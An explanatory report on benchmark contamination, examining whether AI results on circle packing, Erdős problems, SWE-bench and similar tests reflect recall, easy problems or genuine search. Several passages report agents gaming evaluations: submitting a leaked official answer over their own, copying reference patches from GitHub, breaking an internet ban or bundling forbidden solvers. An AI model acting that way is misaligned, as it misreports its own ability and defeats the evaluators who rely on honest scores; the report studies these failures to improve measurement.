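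The hint contains no construction, but it gives the search a reason to continue, as a remembered record value would. The exponent is also a clue, because a field of *q* = *p*<sup>2</sup> elements contains a smaller field whose size is the square root of *q*, and the term *q*<sup>3/2</sup> suggests using it. The formula may also have led the model to recall the published constructions, which come with almost the same formula. The variety of the model's constructions suggests that it did more than reproduce one of these. But this single comparison can't show whether the hint helped by giving the model a better target or by helping it remember published work.

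In another experiment, the team gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper with a complicated construction and asked it to reproduce that construction in code. It took a few hundred rounds to succeed, and it improved slightly on the construction for small primes. So gradual improvement is not good evidence that a solution didn't come from the literature, although the near-instant Gaussians are good evidence of recall.

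### The record for 26 circles

More systems have matched or beaten one another on circle packing than on any other problem. The record before AlphaEvolve was a sum of 2.634, from a list that gives only three decimals. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586 in May 2025. In September, *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reported a new best packing of 2.63598 after only 150 programs. *The FM Agent* (2025) reported 2.635974 in October.

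ShinkaEvolve's improvement on AlphaEvolve's result may not reflect a better arrangement of circles. Georgiev and colleagues explain that their published packing was simplified, with truncated values, because they only needed to beat a record given to three decimal places. Others then refined the packing, and a brief further run of AlphaEvolve beat those refinements. Georgiev and colleagues think further gains depend largely on computing time. The difference of 0.00012 between AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve is less than 0.000005 per circle, which truncation could easily explain.

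Later decimals depend on the verifier's tolerance. If it lets circles overlap or cross the edge by one millionth, every radius can grow by half a millionth, which adds 0.000013 to the sum, more than the difference between ShinkaEvolve's and FM Agent's values. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, note that optimisation software typically allows errors of about this size and tends to exploit them. They therefore tightened the constraints before solving, then enlarged the radii to use up the remaining slack, and checked the final packings with zero tolerance. AlphaEvolve's verifier, which Gideoni and colleagues reused, also allows no overlap. Records from verifiers with different tolerances can't be compared beyond about the fourth decimal.

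Nobody has proved that 2.63598 is the maximum. The circles' total area is at most 1, and for a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. This gives an upper bound of √(*n*/π) for *n* circles, or about 2.877 for 26. The record is 8% below this bound, but the real maximum is probably much closer to the record, since many methods end up near the same value. Without a proof, matching the record only means matching the best result anyone has found.

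### Did the models have access to the answer?

Qwen3-8B cannot have memorised AlphaEvolve's packing, because Alibaba released the model in April 2025, before the packing was published. The Gemini 2.5 models that Gideoni and colleagues used are also too old to have memorised it.

Later models have had plenty of published material to learn from. Davis cited a public repository of AlphaEvolve's results as early as 2 June 2025. He also noted that Asankhaya Sharma had released OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. In November, Georgiev and colleagues put full-precision packings into their own repository. The search records in *EvoDuet* show that by September 2026, an agent with web access could find a discussion of new layouts for this kind of packing on OpenEvolve's GitHub page. In one query, the agent asked for complete coordinates or code near 2.635977 so that the next program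 could use a verified solution directly.

A model that may have seen a published answer can still do poorly on the problem. Gideoni and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve for 300 rounds with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so its training data may include AlphaEvolve's packing. The run reached 2.541, well below what Gemini 2.5 achieved with simpler methods. This was a single run with different software, but the result does not look like a memorised packing.

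The prompts often supply information that the weights may lack. *SeaEvo* (2026) and *Helix* (2026) both give the model AlphaEvolve's result of 2.635, along with the information that dense regions often follow hexagonal patterns and that the edges of the square disturb them. The SeaEvo prompt suggests layers or shells of circles, while the Helix prompt suggests using circles of different sizes and where to put them. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt also suggests placing circles at the corners and edges. The prompts share much of their wording, so the systems' results are not independent.

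The starting program reveals much less. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reprints OpenEvolve's starting program, which places a large circle in the centre and two rings of circles around it, then computes the radii by a rough rule that shrinks any two overlapping circles in proportion. A model has to replace both the placement and the radius rule to get near the record.

Contamination through the prompt can lower the score as well as raise it. Gideoni and colleagues gave two much simpler methods ShinkaEvolve's prompt, which includes expert hints, and the methods reached 2.626 and 2.621. With a minimal prompt that states neither the record nor any layout, the same methods had reached 2.632 and 2.63590. The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes typical of their own system, which fits the earlier finding that the hints helped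 ShinkaEvolve itself.

### Recall, an easy problem or a good search?

A system can match a record because the model recalls the solution, because the problem is easy for any decent optimiser, or because the system searches well. More than one can be true of the same run, but they imply different results. If the match depends on recall, performance should fall sharply when the memorised solution no longer fits. If the problem is easy, simple methods should do about as well as elaborate ones. If the match depends on the search system, that system should beat simple methods given the same model, prompt and budget.

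Gideoni and colleagues made the last comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Their simplest method independently asks Gemini 2.5 Pro for a program up to 2,000 times and keeps the best one. Their other method works in generations of 20 programs. From the second generation on, the prompt contains three earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. ShinkaEvolve, by contrast, has tens of settings for choosing parent programs, models and kinds of edit.

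The method with generations matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so small differences mean little. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve scored 2.63598, slightly better than the 2.63590 from the method with generations, which caught up when the researchers counted programs beyond the budget. In an earlier version of the study, independent sampling also found ShinkaEvolve's packing, using 1,000 samples and a helper function that computes the best radii exactly. ShinkaEvolve's complexity was clearly not needed to reach the record.

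Gideoni and colleagues also criticise earlier comparisons in which competing systems had different prompts, naming the studies behind ShinkaEvolve, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover (introduced in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*). If the prompts differ, a higher score may simply reflect better hints. In ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, the model also continues to learn during the search, which makes it even harder to tell where an improvement came from.

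Conventional software can do much of this work without a language model. Berthold and colleagues gave the textbook constraints for packing circles to two general-purpose solvers, FICO Xpress and SCIP. These solvers have no training data, so they cannot have recalled any solutions. A typical run spent 5,000 seconds on random starting points and up to 10,000 more on a global search. The solvers matched the best known packings in almost all cases. For 32 circles in a square, they raised AlphaEvolve's record from 2.93794 to 2.93957. They also improved the records for 26 and 27 circles in a rectangle of perimeter 4.

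The programs that search agents write also suggest that the agents aren't recalling a memorised layout, because the programs' starting points vary more than we would expect if they were. ShinkaEvolve's best program starts from a spiral, with some circles at the corners and edges. It then alternates between SLSQP and simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse packing to escape a local optimum. The FM Agent's program simulates circles that repel one another and then penalises overlaps more and more heavily. Other programs begin with staggered rows. The programs do all use a good optimiser, and Berthold and colleagues remark that OpenEvolve's model also arrived at SLSQP.

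A small change to the problem gives more direct evidence against recall. The best packings contain circles with a radius of about 0.13. When Gideoni and colleagues limited the radius to 0.1, they ruled out those packings. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods handled the altered problem as well as the original, all reaching a value of 2.514. A stored list of coordinates would no longer have helped, though a remembered layout could still have been a useful starting point.

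Results on larger packings are also hard to explain by recall. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packings of between 101 and 114 circles, found for a total of $28. Packomania, a public database of packings, accepted them. No model can have copied these packings from the database, because the previous entries were worse. Probably few people had tried very hard to improve packings of these sizes, so the earlier records may have been easy to beat.

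The search system matters to some extent, mainly for efficiency. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares a full search system with a stripped-down one, using the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B for both. On the 26-circle problem, the simpler version needed more than twice as many attempts to match the full one. On the 32-circle problem, only the full version beat AlphaEvolve.

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* divided 512 model calls among several parallel runs and gave more calls to the promising ones. With this method, Qwen3-8B reached 1.0003 times the target value, up from 0.9985 with a single run. Llama 3.1-8B improved from 0.843 to 0.953, still well short of the target. The researchers conclude that a hint about the optimiser affects when a good approach appears, while the division of calls affects how well the model develops it. Both depend on the model being able to write a suitable program.

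The evidence therefore suggests that the 26-circle problem is easy for a model that knows how to use a standard optimiser. The model also learned this from training, but it is a general method, not a memorised packing. The model could still have recalled the older layout in any single run, but recall isn't needed to explain the result.

This conclusion does not hold for every problem with a published answer. The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, and in 11 dimensions AlphaEvolve raised the published record from 592 to 593. In the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve reached only 402 and both simple methods reached 438. None of them recalled the published 592-sphere arrangement or found anything close to it. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the difference may not be due to its search method. But if a model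 did match 592, recall would be a more serious possibility than it is for the circles, because the result would be harder to attribute to an optimiser solving an easy problem.

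## Does the same thing happen with programming tasks?

Yes, and the evidence is more direct than in mathematics. Several leading models can reproduce published bug fixes word for word without seeing the code. It is much less clear how much of a programming agent's score comes from memorised fixes, because knowing a project well also helps with bugs whose fixes the model has never seen.

### Why public code is easy to memorise

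SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a GitHub issue, where a user reports a bug or missing feature, with the change that resolved it, called the reference patch. The agent gets the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix. It passes if its own change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

All of this was public before anyone turned it into a benchmark. The issue, the fix and the tests are usually together on GitHub. The fixed code also stays in every later version of the project and in other developers' copies, and release notes describe the fix. Repetition strengthens memorisation, so a fix to a popular project such as Django, a framework for building websites, is especially easy to memorise.

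Sometimes the model doesn't need to remember the solution because the task includes it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of SWE-bench in which almost a third of successful patches involved solutions given in the issue text or comments.

### What a recalled fix looks like

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave contamination as one of two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. While working on this task, GPT-5.2 reasoned that such a parameter might have been added "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in 4.1, a later version than the one the agent was working on.

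OpenAI then deliberately searched for recall. It gave GPT-5 the reference patches and up to 15 turns per task to get details from three other models, none of which could see the code. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 produced the exact lines of one fix from a task number and part of a sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for another fix and quoted a comment that the fix had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a change to Django's username check, including the line numbers, from a task number alone. OpenAI hand-picked these examples and doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks gave similar results.

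OpenAI's other reason was faulty tests, which make recall more valuable. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). In one, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the agent chooses that name. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, an agent with no recall could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

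### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed fixing. The models had no access to the code or even a list of files. On SWE-bench Verified they named a correct file for 60% to 76% of the issues, and o3 did best.

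That figure alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because an experienced Django developer could often name the file too, and about a quarter of the issues mention a file path or an import. The comparisons with other issues are more informative. When the researchers left out issues with these clues, o3 scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified but 50% on newer issues from the same projects. If o3 had just known the projects well, it should have scored about the same on both, unless the right files were harder to identify for the newer issues.

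Liang and colleagues also tested issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, and o3 scored 47% on these. They conclude that models have memorised specific SWE-bench issues and are biased towards the 12 SWE-bench projects. Their chart supports the first claim better than the second, since most models did about as well on the other projects as on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the text gives a range of 50% to 68% for the newer issues without the filter, while the chart shows 43% to 59%.

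In a second test, the researchers deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked the models to recreate them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of each model's five-token sequences also appeared in the real fix. Claude Opus 4 reached 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other projects. OpenAI's models overlapped much less, with at most 13.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

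In the third test, the models saw only the code just before each change. They completed at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The study gives no such figure for newer issues, so it is hard to say how many of these exact matches were short, predictable changes.

### What happens when the names change?

These tests show what models know, but in a real run an agent can also read the code. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, studied how much agents rely on familiarity when they can read the whole project. Their software consistently renames the project's own files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`) and translates the agent's commands back before running them. It also rewords the issue, reorders definitions within files and rewrites code near the bug without changing its behaviour.

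With all four changes, four models scored 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Rewording the issue had little or no effect by itself. Changing the names alone accounted for DeepSeek's entire drop.

One Django task may show why. With the original names, the agent searched for a method name from the issue, found the right file almost at once and finished in 37 actions. It needed 217 actions to reach the same patch after the names were changed.

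However, the lower scores don't show that the agents had memorised the fixes. Changing the names also takes away ordinary knowledge of how Django is organised, which a professional could legitimately use. The alterations might also make the tasks harder. Chen and colleagues checked this by running GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that were newer than the model, and it solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the alterations. This is a small sample. The model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportion here would be only four or five tasks. The average number of actions is more convincing evidence, since it rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the newer issues.

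Before these experiments, human experts had revealed the SWE-bench Verified issues to the models piece by piece, without any code, and checked the models' answers for details that were not yet in the prompt. Every model recalled concrete parts of the patch or tests for more than 18% of the tasks. This is better evidence of memorised fixes than the drop in scores, but it doesn't show how often an agent needs what it memorised to solve the task.

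### Rebuilding biological tools from a paper

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) looked for recall in a larger task than a bug fix, which may be only a few lines long. Agents had to rebuild and train three biological AI tools. ProteinMPNN, from 2022, designs amino-acid sequences that should fold into a given protein shape. RFdiffusion3, from September 2025, generates protein structures. Both have public code. The third, which the researchers don't name, is a closed-source tool that designs molecules.

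The agents had no internet access except to install software packages from approved sources. They had training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the tool's full paper or only its abstract. Four models made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for a total of 72 attempts. With only the abstract, Claude Opus 5's versions of ProteinMPNN averaged 101% of the released tool's score, which measures how well the designs match natural sequences.

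The researchers looked for recall in two ways. First, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts for implementation details that were neither in the supplied material nor standard choices. It labelled 7 attempts as clear recall, where the agent accurately reproduced several non-obvious details, and 17 as suggestive. Of these 24 attempts, 17 were on ProteinMPNN, including all 7 clear cases. This is consistent with memorisation, because ProteinMPNN is the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools.

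The other seven flags are all for one model, Qwen3.8-2.4T, and three of them involve the tool with no public code. Qwen may have picked up details from published discussions of that tool, but false alarms seem at least as likely. Muthupandiyan and colleagues warn that the judge is a weaker model than the agents whose long transcripts it read.

The judge flagged 14 of the 36 attempts with the paper and 10 of the 36 without it. A difference of four attempts could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the paper may have reminded the models of code they had seen, or the judge may have mistaken details from the paper for recall. The researchers note that the difference is consistent with agents simply using information from the paper.

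The second check compares the agent's code with the original. It measures the percentage of the agent's tokens that lie in an exact match of at least 25 consecutive tokens, typically a few lines of Python. On ProteinMPNN, the average was 6.3% for Opus 5 with the abstract, 2.7% for Kimi K3 with the paper, and below 2% for every other combination. On RFdiffusion3, it was never above 0.3%.

Copied code doesn't explain the scores well. With the full paper, Opus 5's overlap fell to 1.6% while its average score rose to 109.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, working from the abstract, had no flags and no measurable overlap but still averaged 82%. The researchers also ran ProteinMPNN's original training code for the same 12 hours, and it reached only 89% of the released tool's performance, so an agent that reproduced this code perfectly would probably have done worse than Opus 5. Memory could still have helped in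 ways that neither check detects, such as by suggesting a good design that the agent then implemented in its own way. The researchers conclude that there is moderate evidence consistent with memorisation of ProteinMPNN and little for the other two tools, but they leave open how much memorisation contributed to the results.

### What replaced SWE-bench Verified?

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. According to Tessl, it has 1,865 longer tasks from public, held-out and commercial projects. The main protection is the private code, which outsiders can't easily train on. But the 731 public tasks come from open-source projects, like those in SWE-bench. OpenAI found some cases of recall there too, though they were rarer and less severe, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch word for word.

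OpenAI withdrew the recommendation a few months later, in its July 2026 paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and cut off all network access except to the model itself. Before that, one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub word for word on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. It must have done so through ability, memory or both, and blocking GitHub doesn't show which. The same uncertainty applies to Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the new version. The reference solutions are all older than the models, and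 the paper acknowledges that its precautions don't address memorisation during training.

Some of the repairs do make recall less useful, though. In 119 tasks, the tests had enforced requirements that were missing from the instructions. The engineers added them, so an agent no longer has to remember or guess them. *TensorBench* (2026), a test of agents on numerical computing software, likewise grades the behaviour of the finished code. It accepts any implementation that passes the full set of tests, but a memorised patch would also pass.

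Other successors use new material. SWE-rebench, the source of Chen and colleagues' 110 newer issues, and SWE-bench-Live keep collecting recent issues. Chen and colleagues object that these collections are small and cover too few kinds of problem. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) contains 284 expert-written tasks on explaining, testing and reorganising code. Its task descriptions and grading criteria are new, but the reference solutions for the reorganisation tasks still come from public project histories.

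Programming contests have a similar problem, since participants and organisers publish solutions and explanations afterwards. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) used problems older than its models' training cutoffs and acknowledges that its scores measure a mix of retrieval and reasoning. It concentrates on the failures, which is a sensible use of old problems because contamination can't explain why a model fails a problem it may have seen. *AlgoSkill* (2026) uses a program to generate new problems, so models can't reuse stored answers, though they can still apply memorised algorithms.

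### Comparing code with mathematical objects

Researchers can compare an agent's bug fix with the published one. Raghavendra and colleagues did this for agents' successful solutions to their reorganisation tasks, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct added lines that two patches share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, while for newly written tests it was around 0.1. They take this as evidence against word-for-word memorisation, because copied solutions would score close to 1.

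That seems right for most of the solutions, but the result is less reassuring than it looks. The paper describes patches with these scores as sharing a third to half of their added lines. But if two patches add equally many lines, a Jaccard similarity of 0.51 means that they share about two thirds of them (2 × 0.51/1.51), and 0.35 means about half. An average can also hide a few complete copies. On the other hand, 64% of these tasks prescribe an interface, so even solutions written without copying would share many lines.

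Matching text is stronger evidence of recall when a model is unlikely to produce it independently. The fix to Django's username check replaces a `$` with `\Z` in two places. Gemini's version is good evidence of recall because the model had seen only a task number, but an agent that had read the issue could easily write the same fix without recalling it. A long comment that matches word for word is much stronger evidence because it could be phrased in many other ways. Anthropic's check applies similar reasoning, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compares each patch with the reference and estimates the probability of memorisation, giving weight to copied code and distinctive comments but discounting overlap that any competent programmer would produce.

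This kind of check works much less well in mathematics, because the solution is the object a program produces rather than the program itself. An agent that remembers the 17-point graph described earlier can write a program that lists the pairs, uses the rule about square numbers, or disguises the answer as the result of a search. All of these programs produce the same graph, but none of them needs to share a line with published code.

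Comparing the agent's object with the published one doesn't reliably show whether the agent remembered it either. Only one graph on 17 points has the required property, apart from renumbering the points, so every correct answer matches the published one whether or not the agent remembered it. A match with the record 26-circle packing is also inconclusive, because an optimiser can reach the record without recall. A match is strong evidence of recall only if many different objects would have satisfied the verifier equally well, as many different patches usually would for a bug.

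## How much does an offline setting control for?

Looking up answers during the test can account for most of an agent's score. On 40 mathematical problems first solved in 2026, agents with web access solved up to 27, while the same agents with no network and no library solved at most seven. Those seven may still include memorised solutions.

### Finding the test online

Agents with web access sometimes find the test itself online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The paper defines search-time contamination as an agent's search turning up clues to an answer on a page derived from the test set. It tested three research agents from the company Perplexity on three public benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). It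 counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

All three agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% of those in SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% of those in GPQA. In one transcript, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one in a user's upload and submitted that instead.

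Questions with leaked answers might just be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Since they made up about 3% of all questions, this leak raised overall scores by at most half a percentage point. The paper points out that one percentage point can change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, but its stronger argument is that nobody can fully trust a score when the agent may have found the answers.

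The count covers only Hugging Face, so it misses answers in papers, blogs and copies on other sites. It also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Some of the later pages had evidently helped, though not necessarily by giving away answers. The date filter was imperfect, because some pages lack dates.

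Removing search altogether closes the gaps left by blocking websites one by one or filtering them by date. Han and colleagues also tested agents without search, and scores dropped sharply on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, where the most elaborate agent lost about two thirds of its score. Much of this loss must come from preventing legitimate research, since these agents are designed to look things up.

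GPQA scores hardly changed under any of these conditions. Han and colleagues conclude that the models can answer most GPQA questions without online material. That is plausible, but GPQA had been public since 2023, and a model that had memorised its answers would also score the same with and without the web.

### A ban on the internet in the prompt

Researchers can also try to keep an agent offline by telling it not to use the internet. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* describes a large experiment that relied partly on such an instruction. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write specialised SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For each of 189 families of formulas, the agent wrote a solver while working with 80% of the formulas, and the researchers tested the finished solver on the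 other 20%.

All the formulas come from a public database. The agents did well in pilot runs with internet access, but the researchers found it "near impossible" to stop them from accidentally picking up information about the withheld formulas. They therefore disabled the search tool and banned internet use for the full experiment.

They then audited all 567 runs, three for each family. A language model read every transcript for signs of network access, helped by a script that searched the agents' commands for download tools and similar terms. The model also read every solver's code to check whether the agent had bundled in an existing solver. A second model reviewed the flagged runs, and people confirmed the violations.

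The audit found four runs with network access and four with bundled solvers. One run was in both groups, so seven runs were invalid. The researchers repeated all seven, and a second audit found nothing wrong with the new ones.

The audit found no violation of the ban in 563 of 567 runs. This is a good record for an instruction in a prompt, but establishing it took enough reading to amount to a second experiment, and people checked only some of the runs that the models had cleared. In hindsight, the researchers would have isolated the sandbox instead.

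However, isolation might not have prevented all seven violations. Three of the runs were invalid only because of a bundled solver, and the sandbox already contained two strong solvers, Kissat and CaDiCaL, which the agents were allowed to use for local experiments but not in their submissions. An agent without network access could still have copied one into its submission.

One failure suggests that the agent had not seen at least some of the withheld formulas. In a family of graph-colouring problems, the withheld part happened to include the only formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses. The specialised solver scored about 10,000 times worse on this family than the best general-purpose solver, but outperformed that solver once the researchers removed the formula. If the agent had seen the formula, it would probably have prepared for it.

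The model's memory matters less here than in a test of whether it can discover new algorithms, because the researchers claim that the generated solvers are fast, not that they contain new algorithms. The solvers mostly combine known algorithms, which GPT-5.6 Sol could have learned from the large public literature on SAT. Remembering whether a formula can be true would not help much, since a solver has to produce either values that make the formula true or a proof that none exist, and a separate program checks the result.

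### The same problems with and without the web

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, measured directly what the network adds. They gave seven agents 40 mathematical problems that had been open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. Each problem was written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and a solution counted only if two independent checkers accepted the agent's Lean proof. The agents had three hours and one attempt per problem in each of three conditions:

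- In the closed-book condition, the agent had no literature at all.
- With frozen retrieval, it could search the preprint server arXiv, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site MathOverflow and a catalogue of papers, but only for material public before 6 January 2026. This was a week before the first solution to any of the problems appeared.
- With the live web, it could search freely, and the researchers logged every page it fetched.

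Freezing the web takes some care because search engines index the current text of pages. A search could return an old page because someone has since added the solution to it. The researchers therefore checked every result against the version of the page from before the cutoff date and showed the agent only that version.

Cutting the sandbox's internet connection doesn't disable search tools that some developers run on their own servers. For the closed-book condition, Yao and colleagues therefore routed every request to the model through a gateway that removed such tools. They also removed clues from the problem files, since at least 35 of the original files recorded the answer to a solved problem. Isolation has to be verified, so they ran 20 checks on every machine.

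Many agents gave up within minutes, so the researchers ran the experiment in two ways. In the first, the session ended when the agent stopped. In the second, they kept resuming the session until the agent submitted a proof that passed an initial check, ran out of time or stopped making any effort. The table shows how many of the 40 problems the agents solved in the second version.

| Model | Closed-book | Frozen retrieval | Live web |
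|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each condition had 560 attempts across both ways of running the agents. The agents succeeded in 28 attempts closed-book (5%), 25 with frozen retrieval (4%) and 181 with the live web (32%). In 167 of the 181 live-web successes, the agent had fetched a page that contained or led to the published solution. For 34 of the 40 problems, somebody had already published a Lean proof that an agent could adapt.

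Erdős problem 152, for example, concerns Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. It is about how many of those sums have no other sum one above or one below them. A Google DeepMind system solved it, and the Lean proof has been public since 3 April 2026. Agents solved the problem in none of 28 attempts without the live web and in 11 of 14 attempts with it. In each of those 11, the agent had first fetched the problem's web page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof.

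Only 14 of the live-web successes came without such a fetch, half the number of closed-book successes. The agents apparently looked up solutions even to problems they could sometimes solve alone. The live-web score is therefore a poor measure of mathematical ability even on the easier problems. Yao and colleagues treat it as a measure of how easy the answers are to find.

The closed-book scores depend on how hard the agent tries. When the researchers let Claude Sonnet 5.5 stop on its own, it typically did so after about 20 seconds and solved nothing. When they kept resuming its sessions, it solved four problems, although in most attempts it only repeated that no progress was possible. Resuming sessions raised GPT-6.1-sol's score from two to seven. A closed-book failure is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't have solved the problem, or that its weights hold no trace of the solution.

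### Did recall raise the closed-book scores?

All 40 problems had published solutions by the time of the test, so some of the seven models may have trained on some of those solutions. To address this, Yao and colleagues worked out which problems each model could fairly attempt.

The evaluation excluded every problem whose solution was public by the model's training cutoff. Where a developer had not published a cutoff, the evaluation used the model's release date, which may exclude more problems than necessary. It also excluded problems that an earlier model from the same developer had solved. This second rule is needed because AI systems now produce many of the solutions. Of the 110 solved problems in the full benchmark, 55 have solutions that credit an AI system with the key mathematics, and OpenAI's models contributed to 46 of these. A developer can train its next model on such a solution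 before anyone outside the company sees it, so a solution published after the cutoff may still have been in the training data.

The rules leave 15 of the 40 problems for OpenAI's two models, which have a cutoff of 30 June 2026. Of the 25 removed, eight had been solved too early and OpenAI models had solved the other 17. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same cutoff but keeps 30 problems, because Anthropic's models had solved far fewer of them.

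The excluded problems allow a rough test of recall, since a model may have seen their solutions and should do better on them if it remembers those solutions. Working closed-book, GPT-6.1-sol solved four of the 15 eligible problems (27%) and three of the 25 excluded ones (12%), the opposite of what recall would produce. The seven agents together, with resumed sessions, solved 13 of 133 eligible problems (10%) and six of 147 excluded ones (4%). So recall did not visibly raise the scores.

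These numbers are too small to support a much stronger conclusion. If GPT-6.1-sol's seven successes had been spread at random over the 40 problems, four or more would have been among the 15 eligible ones about 22% of the time.

More importantly, the two groups are not equally hard. Three problems account for 44 of the 53 successes without the live web. Agents solved these three in about half of their attempts, and the other 37 in less than 1%. Mathematicians had solved all three with short constructions after June 2026, so the problems are eligible for OpenAI's models. The difference in difficulty is partly a result of how Yao and colleagues chose the problems. They generally required a problem to be important, but relaxed this for problems that people had solved after the cutoff. The excluded group includes the unit distance conjecture, which had been open for decades.

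If GPT-6.1-sol solved all three easy problems, then among the rest it solved one of 12 eligible problems (8%) and three of 25 excluded ones (12%). The comparison now points slightly towards recall, but this difference is also too small to mean anything. Recall could explain all three of its successes on excluded problems or none of them.

A model that remembers the idea behind a solution must still turn it into a Lean proof. With the live web, GPT-6.1-sol could read the published solutions, but it still solved only 15 of its 25 excluded problems. A model working from memory would usually have less information than one that can read the solution, so recall probably had a limited effect on these problems.

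The proof of Erdős problem 152 had been public for nearly three months before the cutoff of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it could have been in their training data, but none of them reproduced it offline. This fits the evidence that a text usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model can reproduce it. Solutions to recently solved problems have had little time to be copied, so they should be harder to recall than solutions to old, famous ones. Even if the models rarely recalled solutions to these problems, they may more often recall a construction that has been in textbooks for decades.

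### Why an older library made no difference

In Yao and colleagues' experiment, agents solved slightly fewer problems with frozen retrieval than closed-book, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Frozen retrieval gave them access to almost everything a mathematician could have read in January 2026, but, unlike the live web, it mostly excluded the solutions.

A local library also made no difference in Adamczewski's comparison in *OEIS Open*. The comparison used a random 100 of the benchmark's 492 conjectures, which come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and are also written in Lean. Agents could spend up to $200 on each conjecture. Neither the sandbox nor the separate containers that compiled and checked the proofs had a network connection.

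Claude Fable 5 scored highest without the library, resolving 44 of the 100 conjectures. The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not run with the library, so the finding applies only to somewhat older models. With 100 conjectures, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a small benefit from the library could have gone unnoticed.

The library probably contained little that would help. Its papers date from 2022 or earlier, and some of the conjectures are newer. For 47% of the 492 conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Adamczewski thinks most of them have received little attention.

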